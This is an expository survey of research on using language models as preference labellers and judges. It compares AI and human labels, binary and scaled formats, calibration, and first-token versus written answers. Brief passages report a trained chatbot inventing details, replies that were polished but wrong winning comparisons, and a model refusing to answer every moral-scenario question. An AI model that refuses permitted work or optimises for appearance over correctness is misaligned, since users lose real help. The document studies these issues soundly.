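Lee and colleagues compare the labeller's 78.0% with an earlier estimate that human annotators agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of the same dataset. The two figures aren't directly comparable because, for summaries, the researchers kept only pairs on which the human annotator had expressed a strong preference, which removed many of the close calls that people disagree about. The labeller would probably have scored lower on the full dataset. A labeller that errs less often than people do can also agree with them more than they agree with one another, so agreement between annotators isn't an upper limit on its score.

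### What the two kinds of labels produced

Lee and colleagues then trained chatbots from the extra-small PaLM 2 model. Using the full training sets, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a separate chatbot. Human evaluators ranked the outputs without ties. In the table, "baseline" means the model before reinforcement learning, and each figure is the percentage of comparisons won by the chatbot named first. Longer outputs tend to win, so the researchers also estimated the figures for outputs of equal length.

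| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Human labels against baseline | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| AI labels against human labels | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

Neither head-to-head result differed significantly from 50%. On summaries, controlling for length removed more than half of the lead over the baseline for both kinds of labels. Lee and colleagues also found that the chatbot trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. In a blind test on 70 examples, neither did significantly better on accuracy, coverage or coherence.

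For harmlessness, evaluators judged whether each reply was harmless instead of ranking pairs, because many pairs contained two equally safe replies and were hard to rank. They judged 88% of the replies from the chatbot trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. This is the study's clearest result in favour of AI labels, though a chatbot that refused every request would score 100%.

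The reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than the one trained on AI labels on all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. Some advantage was to be expected, because its training labels came from the same source as the test. Despite the eight-point gap in helpfulness, the chatbot trained with AI labels was no worse. Adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help with summaries. The model trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

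These results cover tasks on which reinforcement learning from preferences already worked. Lee and colleagues also tried a Stanford preference dataset, but left it out because neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after correcting for length.

### Scoring replies without a reward model

A reward model learns from replies that the chatbot wrote before training. As training changes the chatbot, its replies become less like those earlier ones, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. Lee and colleagues avoided this with direct RLAIF, in which the labeller scores each new reply during training.

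The labeller rates a reply from 1 to 10. The researchers take the probability it assigns to each of the ten scores, rescale these probabilities to add up to one, and use them to compute a weighted average of the scores. If the labeller gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the reply gets 7.1. They then rescale the average to between −1 and 1, so 7.1 becomes about 0.36 if the conversion is linear.

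The labeller in this experiment was the extra-small model, the same size as the chatbot in training. People preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same labeller's pairwise choices were first used to train a reward model. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred direct RLAIF's 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. On helpfulness, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the labeller and the untrained chatbot were the same model.

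Direct RLAIF replaced the pairwise choice with a rating, removed the reward model, and scored fresh replies instead of old ones. Lee and colleagues credit the last two changes for the result, but the experiment made all three at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The change of format could well matter. The extra-small labeller's pairwise choices matched people's on only 62.7% of summaries, and *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings of two replies disagreed with a direct ranking of the same replies in 60% of comparisons, for both people and models.

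A labeller can also give a direct reward through pairwise comparisons. In *PrivacyAlign*, the labeller compares every pair in a group of new replies, scoring each comparison from −2 to +2. A reply's reward is its average score against the others, so a reply that scores +2, +1 and −1 against three rivals gets 0.67. The number of comparisons rises quickly with the size of the group. Sixteen replies need 120 comparisons, but only 16 ratings if each is rated on its own.

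### Are the labels responsible for the improvement?

If a model trained on AI labels beats a baseline, that shows the labels helped, but the model might have improved more if the stronger model that labelled the data had written good replies for it to imitate. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compares these two uses of a strong model.

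The researchers noticed that many open chatbots had first learned to imitate replies by GPT-3.5 and had then trained on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The preference stage might look effective only because it introduced GPT-4. To test this, they trained several open models in different ways on a fixed set of user prompts. One version imitated GPT-3.5's replies to all the prompts. Another imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. A third imitated GPT-4's replies to all of them.

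The researchers measured how often each model's replies to 805 instructions beat those of an older model. Training on GPT-4's preferences raised this win rate by over 10 percentage points for most of the models, compared with imitating GPT-3.5. Imitating GPT-4 worked as well as training on its preferences, or better, for every model. Models that had already learned from GPT-4's replies gained little or nothing more from its preferences. Results were similar when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

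The test should have favoured the preference labels, because the same model, with the same prompt, supplied them and judged the results. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on preferences can only promote replies that appear in the comparisons. They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible actions, in which a strong teacher's actions ranked around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Training on error-free preferences between its own actions improved the student, but it still did worse than a student that copied the teacher, because few of the actions being compared were as good as the teacher's.

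This weakens the evidence that AI labels can improve on a baseline, but not the evidence that they can replace human labels. Lee and colleagues trained their two chatbots in nearly the same way apart from the source of the labels, so a weak starting point would have helped both. Training the chatbot to imitate the labeller's summaries might have worked just as well as using the labeller's preferences, because the baseline had learned to summarise from Reddit users and the labeller was much larger than the chatbot. A larger labeller cannot explain the gains they found when the labeller was the same size as the chatbot, or even the same model.

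Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their result to human preferences. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, so human preferences can teach a chatbot things that human-written examples do not. For a language model, writing may be the easier task, because it requires reading only the prompt, while comparing two long replies means reading both. The researchers still expected AI preferences to be useful if the labels are good and the comparisons include enough good replies.

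### Where preferences improve and correctness does not

The tasks in Google's comparison have no answer key. On questions with right and wrong answers, early AI labels were much worse. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, had GPT-3.5 compare replies to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts at Tencent. The labeller wrote out a comparison and then scored both replies. It did this in both orders, and the higher average score decided the label. Human evaluators checked 500 pairs from each main category:

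| Type of prompt | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% |
| Mathematics | 56% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 48% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% |

The check left out ties, so guessing would have scored 50%. On multiple-choice questions the labels were useless. Li and colleagues found that the labeller tended to favour detailed, attractively written replies, whether or not they were right.

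A chatbot trained on these labels did better or worse than the starting model depending on what human evaluators were asked. When they compared the two models' replies, the trained chatbot won 58% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. But when they answered a yes/no question about whether each reply was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and of real help, the share of satisfactory replies fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. Training had made already acceptable replies longer and better presented, which won comparisons, but had introduced new mistakes into other replies. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical poem, the chatbot added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

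The evaluation used only 240 prompts, so the fall in satisfaction amounts to 11 replies and could partly be chance. But the average score on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 steps of training.

To fix the labels, Li and colleagues gave the labeller the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The labeller ranked every right reply above every wrong one, then compared the right replies by their reasoning. The researchers left pairs of wrong replies out of the training. Label accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. With these labels and some extra training on harmful prompts, the chatbot gave satisfactory replies 65% of the time and still won 57% of comparisons against the starting model. The accuracy figures are out of date because GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models,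 which can solve most such questions without being given the answers. The gap between being preferred and being correct also appeared in the human evaluations, so it does not depend on the labeller being an older model.

### A model that labels its own training data

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label a dataset and then trained it on those labels, without human labels or a stronger labeller. They call this method Internal Coherence Maximization.

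The researchers turn every task into a yes/no question. For preferences, the model reads a request, two responses and the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. It must answer "True" or "False", so this is still a forced pairwise choice.

The method then searches for the set of labels that fits together best. With 100 provisionally labelled claims, for example, the researchers hide one label, show the model the other 99, and record the probability it gives to the hidden one. They do this for every claim and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. The total is high when the labels follow a single idea the model recognises, because each label is then easy to predict from the rest.

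Labelling every claim "True" would also make each label easy to guess, so the score penalises contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Lee and colleagues used the reversed order to average out position bias, while this method uses it to rule out whole sets of labels.

There are far too many possible label sets to check them all. The search begins with eight claims labelled at random. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the model's most probable label given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set.

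Wen and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, using Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Training on the model's own labels gave clearly higher accuracy than training on the dataset's human labels. Each human training label came from one crowd worker, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. The method can therefore beat labels from single crowd workers, which are a lower standard than careful human labelling. On arithmetic problems and common misconceptions, where the correct answers are better defined, the method matched training on the correct labels.

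The researchers wrote that the results at first seemed too good to be true. They repeated the experiments after removing the labels from the files, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code and another model.

Wen and colleagues also ran a test on a commercial scale. A pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs, and they trained a reward model on the labels and then used it to train a chatbot. On average, this chatbot scored about as well as one trained through high-quality human labels, but it scored higher on conversation and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. The scores came from the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 4 Opus, not from people, so they would not reveal a bias that this reward model shared with the model that labelled the pairs.

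The researchers tested the method on a deliberately impossible task. They built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guessing, because it could not infer this preference from the poems or the question. Similarly, the labellers of German survey answers could not infer from a category's name that blanks belonged under "no reason". A developer whose idea of a good reply differs from the common one still has to supply examples or instructions.

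*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such labels can work. It treats the search for labels that fit together as a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting accidents in its training data by favouring simple explanations. An explanation counts as simple if the pretrained model assigns it a high probability. Those probabilities are the best practical guide available because the model has learned from an enormous amount of text. On this account, the labels draw on knowledge the model already has, which is consistent with both the success on helpfulness and the failure on the poems.

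### Using human labels to guide the model's

Most developers can combine human and AI labels, as in the largest open preference dataset of 2025. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking and relabelling.

In the first stage, human annotators verified a small set of preference pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each pair it got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. In the second stage, they used reward models from the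 first to help sort tens of millions more pairs without further human work. A pair stayed in the dataset unchanged if the main reward model predicted its existing label with high confidence.

Liu and colleagues considered scoring each reply separately more effective, but they used pairwise choices because it was too hard to make people and language models apply the same scoring standard. Both could pick the better of two replies.

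On seven tests of how well a reward model picks the better reply, one of their models with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3%. The best earlier open reward model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%, and GPT-4o, used as a labeller without special training, averaged 70.4%. The researchers removed parts of their method and found that both the human labels and the human examples in the prompts contributed to the result. This supports using a small number of careful human labels to steer a much larger number of AI labels, though it doesn't show how an equally large set of human labels would have performed. Nobody is likely to pay for a human-labelled set that large, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts human comparisons at $2 to $5 each, which would be at least $52 million for 26 million pairs.

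The same guide puts the usual agreement between AI and human preferences at 85–90%, well above anything Lee and colleagues measured. Newer labellers may explain some of the difference. The choice of pairs may also contribute, since the guide also advises discarding pairs that annotators disagree on.

Existing labels can also be used to filter a model's judgments. To train a reward model that explains its choices, *RightDiff* (2026) has a large Qwen model list the differences between two replies, write criteria without seeing the replies, apply the criteria and state a preference. It discards the whole judgment if the preference contradicts the dataset's existing label. That label is very reliable for some of the programming pairs, because the dataset's creators deliberately put a bug into one of the two programs. Labels for ordinary conversation can be wrong, in which case the filter removes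 correct judgments and keeps those that repeat the mistake.

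## Why might a forced binary choice be more reliable than an open answer?

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* advises developers who use a language model as a judge to choose "pairwise comparison or pass/fail for more reliability". The guide cites no experiment for this, but the advice is common and several arguments support it. Some are reasons to prefer any fixed set of answers over free text, and others apply to pairwise comparison but not to pass/fail.

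### More repeatable or more correct?

"Reliability" in advice like this can mean that repeated labelling gives the same answer, or that the answers are right. A binary format can improve the first without improving the second. Suppose that two raters score four items from 1 to 5, and a developer then counts a score of 4 or more as "yes":

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Labels after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
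| A | 1 | 2 | no, no |
| B | 2 | 3 | no, no |
| C | 4 | 5 | yes, yes |
| D | 3 | 4 | no, yes |

The raters never give the same score, so their exact agreement is 0%. After the cut it is 75%, although neither rater has changed their mind. Agreement rises because the cut discards distinctions on which they differed, such as the one between 1 and 2. If each rater instead used their own scores to choose the better item in every pair, they would agree on all six pairs, because rater 2 scores every item one point higher than rater 1.

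Agreement between runs doesn't show whether item D deserves a "yes". Suppose a reply deserves a 3, but a lenient labeller gives it a 4 on half of its runs and a 5 on the rest. Two runs then give the same score only half the time. With the same cut at 4, every run gives the reply the same wrong label, "yes".

A binary format also makes accuracy look better simply because a random guess is right half the time with two answers, compared with a fifth of the time with five.

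### Nothing to interpret and no room to hedge

The most practical argument is that a fixed answer can be used directly as a label. Anthropic suggests in its developer documentation that a model grading outputs should answer only "correct" or "incorrect", or give a score from 1 to 5, because purely qualitative judgments are hard to assess quickly and at scale. This argument is sound, but it supports a five-point scale as much as a yes/no question.

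A forced choice doesn't always remove the step of turning prose into a label. Both companies also recommend letting the model reason before it gives its verdict, so it still has to reduce its own prose to one word. A developer who stores only that word will not see a mistake made at that point.

A second argument is that two options leave no room to hedge. The AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), written for people who test language-model products, argues that annotators using rating scales disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and often choose middle values to avoid a hard decision. An open answer gives them even more room to hedge, since they can write that a dose is "arguably on the high side".

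The evidence for this retreat is mixed. The students in the experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev spread their ratings evenly, with no noticeable preference for the middle. But language models do seem to draw fewer distinctions when they score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot replies in two ways. When it scored each reply separately from 0 to 100, it gave both replies the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared the two directly, with ties allowed, it declared a tie in only 3.9%.

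GPT-5 could often tell which reply was better even when it had given both the same score. On 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one reply, it nearly always named a winner when asked to compare the two directly, and it was right 78.5% of the time. The improvement came from asking for a comparison, not from forbidding ties, since GPT-5 was free to answer "tie" throughout. Forbidding ties would have changed few answers because it rarely gave that one.

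A labeller can still be uncertain when it names a winner, but a hard label doesn't record that uncertainty. In the direct comparisons, accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with very different ones.

### Recognising a good answer

OpenAI's guide also states that language models are better at discriminating between options than at generating open-ended answers. People, too, often find it easier to spot the better of two proofs than to write one.

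If judging a reply is easier than writing one, that is a reason to use models as labellers, but it is little reason to prefer a binary choice to an open answer. A labeller assessing a medical reply is judging someone else's work whether it writes free text or answers "yes" or "no".

The premise holds only in part. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic had models answer questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the answers that the largest model judged more likely true than false were right much more often than its answers overall. Without examples, its probabilities stayed close to 50% and were poorly calibrated. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was no better than chance at recognising correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

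Choosing the best of several options can also be easier than knowing whether any of them is good. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and accuracy dropped sharply. The labeller could no longer rely on comparing concrete options. It can make that kind of comparison in a pairwise choice, but not in a yes/no question about a single item.

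### Comparing without a shared scale

The rating example showed another advantage of pairwise choices, which is that the raters didn't need to agree on what a 3 means. The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave this idea a mathematical form in 1927 with his law of comparative judgment. On his account, a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. In the simplest version, the impressions of all items vary independently and by the same amount, σ. If μ(A) and μ(B) are the typical values,

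P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one σ gives A a 76% chance of winning. Like the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, this one contains only the difference between the two values, so a rater who is equally generous to everything makes the same choices as a strict one.

Writers on language-model judges make the same argument. Wolfe, in the newsletter Deep (Learning) Focus, argues that scores given separately fluctuate more than comparisons because the model must keep a fairly consistent internal scale. Yan, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, considers pairwise comparison more reliable for subjective qualities such as tone, but prefers judging items one at a time for more objective ones such as toxicity.

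GPT-5's results fit this. On pairs without a tie, its direct comparisons matched the reference labels 81.1% of the time, compared with 75.2% for preferences derived from its scores. Counting each tie as half right changes these figures to 80.6% and 60.5%. The task was made easier by 500 of the 7,000 pairs, which included a deliberately unhelpful reply. Landesberg found less consistent gains when the task was to pick the best of four replies.

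People showed no such gain. Dsouza and Kovatchev had two students rate replies separately and also compare them. The students chose the same option in 59% of comparisons, while the preferences implied by their ratings matched 54% of the time. If "neither" counts as compatible with either choice, agreement is 81% for comparisons and 86% for ratings. The kappas were 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings. The students also disagreed on different items in each format, so comparing removed some disagreements and created others. Their instructions were deliberately vague, and two people who mean different things by "quality" will still disagree when they compare replies.

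Thurstone's argument does not support yes/no questions, because a question like "Is this dose safe?" requires labellers to use the same cut-off on a scale. The two raters disagreed on item D because their cut-offs differed.

### Do the answer tokens give usable probabilities?

A soft label is easy to read from the labeller's probabilities when there are only two fixed answers. This is much harder with an open answer, because the probability of one judgment is spread over many wordings. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues expected their soft labels to be well calibrated because the labeller was answering a multiple-choice question.

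They based this on results from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples. The largest model was also well calibrated when judging whether a single proposed answer was true or false, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

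Those were pretrained models, which had only learned to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a chatbot trained further with human feedback, and its calibration looked very poor. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem. For two options, this divides the log odds by 2.5, which turns a probability of 0.98 into 0.83.

Later work confirmed that further training damages calibration and found that the damage varies a great deal. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why pretraining produces calibrated answers. The theory covers models trained to match the probabilities of text, and it neither predicts nor rules out calibration after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which favours models that guess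 confidently.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pretrained and chat versions of six open models on four-option exam questions. They either had the model choose among the options or asked it about each option separately and read the probability it gave to "true". The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's probability and how often it was right, where zero is perfect.

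| Model | Choosing among four: pretrained | Choosing among four: chat | True or false: pretrained | True or false: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

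Every chat model was more accurate than its pretrained version but worse calibrated. A model choosing between four competing options must give them probabilities that add up to one, but a model asked separately whether each option is true or false can call them all true. If it did so with complete certainty, its error would be 0.75, and the smaller Gemma model's error was close to that.

Rescaling the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" so that they add up to one corrects only for the probability that went to other tokens. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) separates this uncertainty about the format of the reply from the model's uncertainty about the answer. The split between "Yes" and "No" can still be badly wrong after rescaling.

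Pairwise choices show the same overconfidence. Landesberg read the probabilities of "A" and "B" on 490 pairs and found most of them close to 0 or 1. When the labeller gave A a probability above 0.8, that probability averaged 0.98, but A was the better reply only 61% of the time. A temperature of 2.5 would have been far too low to correct this. When the labeller instead stated in words how likely A was to be better, the average error fell from 0.27 to 0.12. But in all six chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the stated percentages were further off than the token probabilities, so developers have to test both methods on their own items.

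Many current labellers don't provide usable token probabilities, so researchers can't use them to measure confidence. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 19 language models through their providers' interfaces, and none returned usable token probabilities, so the models had to state their confidence instead. Three of Anthropic's Claude models did this best. The lowest median calibration error was 0.066, about the same as for the pretrained models in the table.

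The same study tested a "decision model", a system that returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no text. Its median error was 0.157, lower than that of 16 of the 19 language models. But on a task about empathy its error was 0.538, and only 38% of the labels it gave with at least 0.9 confidence were correct. A fixed set of answers therefore makes a probability easy to obtain but does not make it trustworthy, and the best-calibrated labellers in this comparison could supply one without using answer tokens.

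### Counting the errors

Two rates describe the errors in binary labels: the share of items labelled "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and the share labelled "yes" when the correct answer is no. A five-point scale needs 20 such rates, so a sample of 200 checked items estimates each one much less precisely. Open answers have to be converted into labels before anyone can calculate these rates.

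A developer can use these two numbers, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, to correct totals. In the earlier example of two political parties, one party looked more hostile only because the labeller's false-alarm rate was higher for its posts. The true share of hostile posts is

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

which gives 30% for both parties. The correction works only because there is a separate table for each party. One table for all the posts would have averaged the two false-alarm rates and left a false difference between the groups.

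For pairwise choices, the rows of the table are "the first reply is better" and "the second reply is better". Unequal error rates in the two rows reveal position bias. The table does not show whether the labeller favours long replies unless someone sorts the pairs by length.

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 can also estimate such tables without reference labels. It infers each labeller's error rates and the true labels together, from how several labellers agree. Because it handles any number of categories, it gives no reason to prefer a binary choice. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that such methods assume labellers err independently, given the true answer. Language models trained on similar data share errors, which violates that assumption and can make the wrong label look the most probable.

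### What a binary label leaves out

A hard binary label carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. It carries less when one answer is rare. If a share *p* of the labels are "yes", the average is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per label, which is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and only 0.14 when 2% of items are positive. A five-point scale whose scores are equally common carries 2.32 bits, and counting 4 and 5 as "yes" reduces that to 0.97.

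Some of what disappears is noise, which is why the two raters agreed more afterwards, but some is useful information. Landesberg simulated a labeller with a fixed amount of noise and measured how much of the possible improvement over random selection it achieved when choosing between replies. It achieved 57.6% with continuous scores, 51.1% with ten score levels and 40.8% with five.

A forced binary choice loses information, including how strong a preference is. In the comparisons by Dsouza and Kovatchev, the students judged one reply to be much better in 36% of cases and only a little better in 44%. A forced choice records both in the same way, along with the cases where they saw no difference. Keeping the labeller's probabilities preserves some of these differences in strength, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that doing so improves later regression analysis.

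A yes-or-no answer can't record a problem that the question didn't ask about, even if the answer is stored as a probability. If a developer asks whether a medical reply uses the patient's weight correctly, the right answer may be "yes" even though the recommended dose could kill them. A labeller writing freely might have mentioned that the dose was dangerous.

### Can many binary labels recover the lost detail?

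Defenders of binary labels argue that they take little effort to make, so a developer can collect many. The AI Evals FAQ recommends replacing a rating of factual accuracy with several yes-or-no checks, for example whether a text contains each of five expected facts. The number of facts found gives a graded score, but it covers only the facts that someone thought to check.

Another way is to repeat one question in the training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict how likely it was to know the answer to a trivia question. They sampled 30 answers to each question and marked each right or wrong. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which taught the model a probability of two thirds.

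Labelling each item repeatedly isn't necessary if there are enough similar items. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) compares training on 5,000 prompts with ten preference labels each to training on 50,000 prompts with one label each. Each label records only which reply the labeller preferred. But if the labeller prefers the first reply in 70 of 100 similar pairs, a model trained with a suitable loss minimises that loss by predicting a 0.7 probability of that preference for every pair, so in expectation it recovers the graded preference. The labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the recovered preference is that model's and not necessarily people's.

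Repeated binary choices can show differences of degree only if the answers vary, and vary more on close cases than on clear ones. If a labeller always prefers A to B and B to C, its answers give the order of the three but not the distances between them. High repeatability is a reason to use binary labels, but it therefore also makes differences of degree harder to recover by asking again. GPT-4 never changed its label for most of the texts that Pangakis and colleagues had it label repeatedly, so further runs would have added very little.

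The labels must also vary independently of one another. Thirty independent labels estimate a share of two thirds with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the errors in every pair of labels have a correlation of 0.5, thirty labels estimate the share only about as precisely as two independent ones, and even a thousand do no better than two. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

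Human labels can make up for part of this. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines the verdicts of a panel of models into one probability for each pair, then adjusts it using human-labelled comparisons. Keeping the weaker models in the panel usually gave better probabilities than removing them, because a model that errs predictably still provides information once the adjustment accounts for its bias.

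## Do fixed answers give better labels than free text?

Developers can restrict a labeller's answers in several ways, and some work much better than others. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, supports reading token probabilities, restricting what the model may write, and letting it write freely before classifying the text. A developer who restricts the answer can only list the permitted answers in the prompt, or can also use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that doesn't fit those answers while the model writes.

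For example, a researcher might show the labeller the chatbot reply that recommends 780 mEq of bicarbonate and ask, "Does the reply recommend a safe dose? Answer Yes or No." The correct label is "No". The labeller's probabilities for the first token of its answer might be 0.50 for "The", 0.22 for "Yes", 0.18 for "No" and 0.10 for everything else.

| Method | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the answers in the prompt | The labeller doesn't follow the instruction and writes "The arithmetic is right, but this dose is not safe." | "No", if a person or program reads the sentence correctly |
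| Constrained decoding | Software sets every probability except those of "Yes" and "No" to zero, and the labeller writes the more probable of the two | "Yes" |
| Reading the first token | A program divides 0.22 and 0.18 by their sum | 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.45 for "No" |

Both stricter methods get this item wrong, because the probability of a first token covers every reply that begins with it. Part of the 0.22 belongs to replies like "Yes, the formula is right, but the dose is too high", which mean "no". Pairwise choices have a similar problem when the options are "A" and "B", because "A" is also an English word. A labeller that is likely to write "A safer dose appears in reply B" gives "A" a high probability even though it prefers B.

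When every permitted answer is a single token and the software takes the most probable one, constrained decoding and reading the first token always give the same hard label. Longer answers can cause a further error, because constrained decoding usually picks one token at a time. Suppose the permitted answers are "safe" (0.45), "not safe" (0.30) and "not stated" (0.25). Constrained decoding picks "not" first, because the two answers that start with it have a combined probability of 0.55. The label then becomes "not safe", even though "safe" is the most probable answer. Binary questions with one-token answers avoid this error.

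### When the first token and the written answer disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six open chat models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its written answer. The two differed on 51% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, 13% for the largest, and between 9% and 15% for three Mistral models.

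The written answers were more accurate for all six models, by 6.1 percentage points for the smallest Llama 2 model but by less than one point for the Mistral models. For one Mistral model, the two methods chose different options on 15% of questions, yet their accuracies were 52.0% and 51.2%. Two sets of labels can therefore score almost the same against a reference while disagreeing on many items.

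Some of the mismatches were refusals. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer any of the moral scenarios questions in its written responses, but its token probabilities still produced an option for each one. The same could happen with toxic comments, and the developer would then store labels for comments that the model had refused to label.

The prompt also swayed first-token answers more easily. When the prompt for a set of opinion questions included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave "C" as the largest Llama 2 model's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a strict instruction and no sample. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found that changing the prompt affected written answers less than first-token answers, except when the two already matched, in which case they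 were about equally stable.

The problem persisted in newer models. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked how often the most probable first token was one of the option letters. They then tried starting the model's reply for it with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table shows the results on MMLU.

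| Model | First token is an option letter | With the opening phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 10.7% | 41.2% |

The probabilities of the answer letters can be informative even when the most probable token is not a letter. Llama 3.1 rarely began its answer with a letter, but the most probable of the four letters was right 63.1% of the time, and the opening phrase raised that to 68.4%. The phrase raised accuracy on MMLU for all eight models in the study, although for some by less than a point. Adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options was less dependable and lowered accuracy for four of the eight.

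The opening phrase also improved calibration. For Llama 3.1 on MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.206 to 0.129, still far from perfect. A developer who reads soft labels from token probabilities therefore has good reason to include such a phrase. The prompt in *Constitutional AI* ended with "The answer is:", which serves much the same purpose.

### Unstable models or rigid scoring?

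Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that when a labeller looks unreliable because small changes to the prompt change many of its answers, the cause is often how the answers are read. They gave seven models the same test questions in 12 differently worded prompts and scored the answers in two ways. On multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. The other method let the model write its answer, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash decided whether it matched the correct one.

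On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini scored the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, and the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

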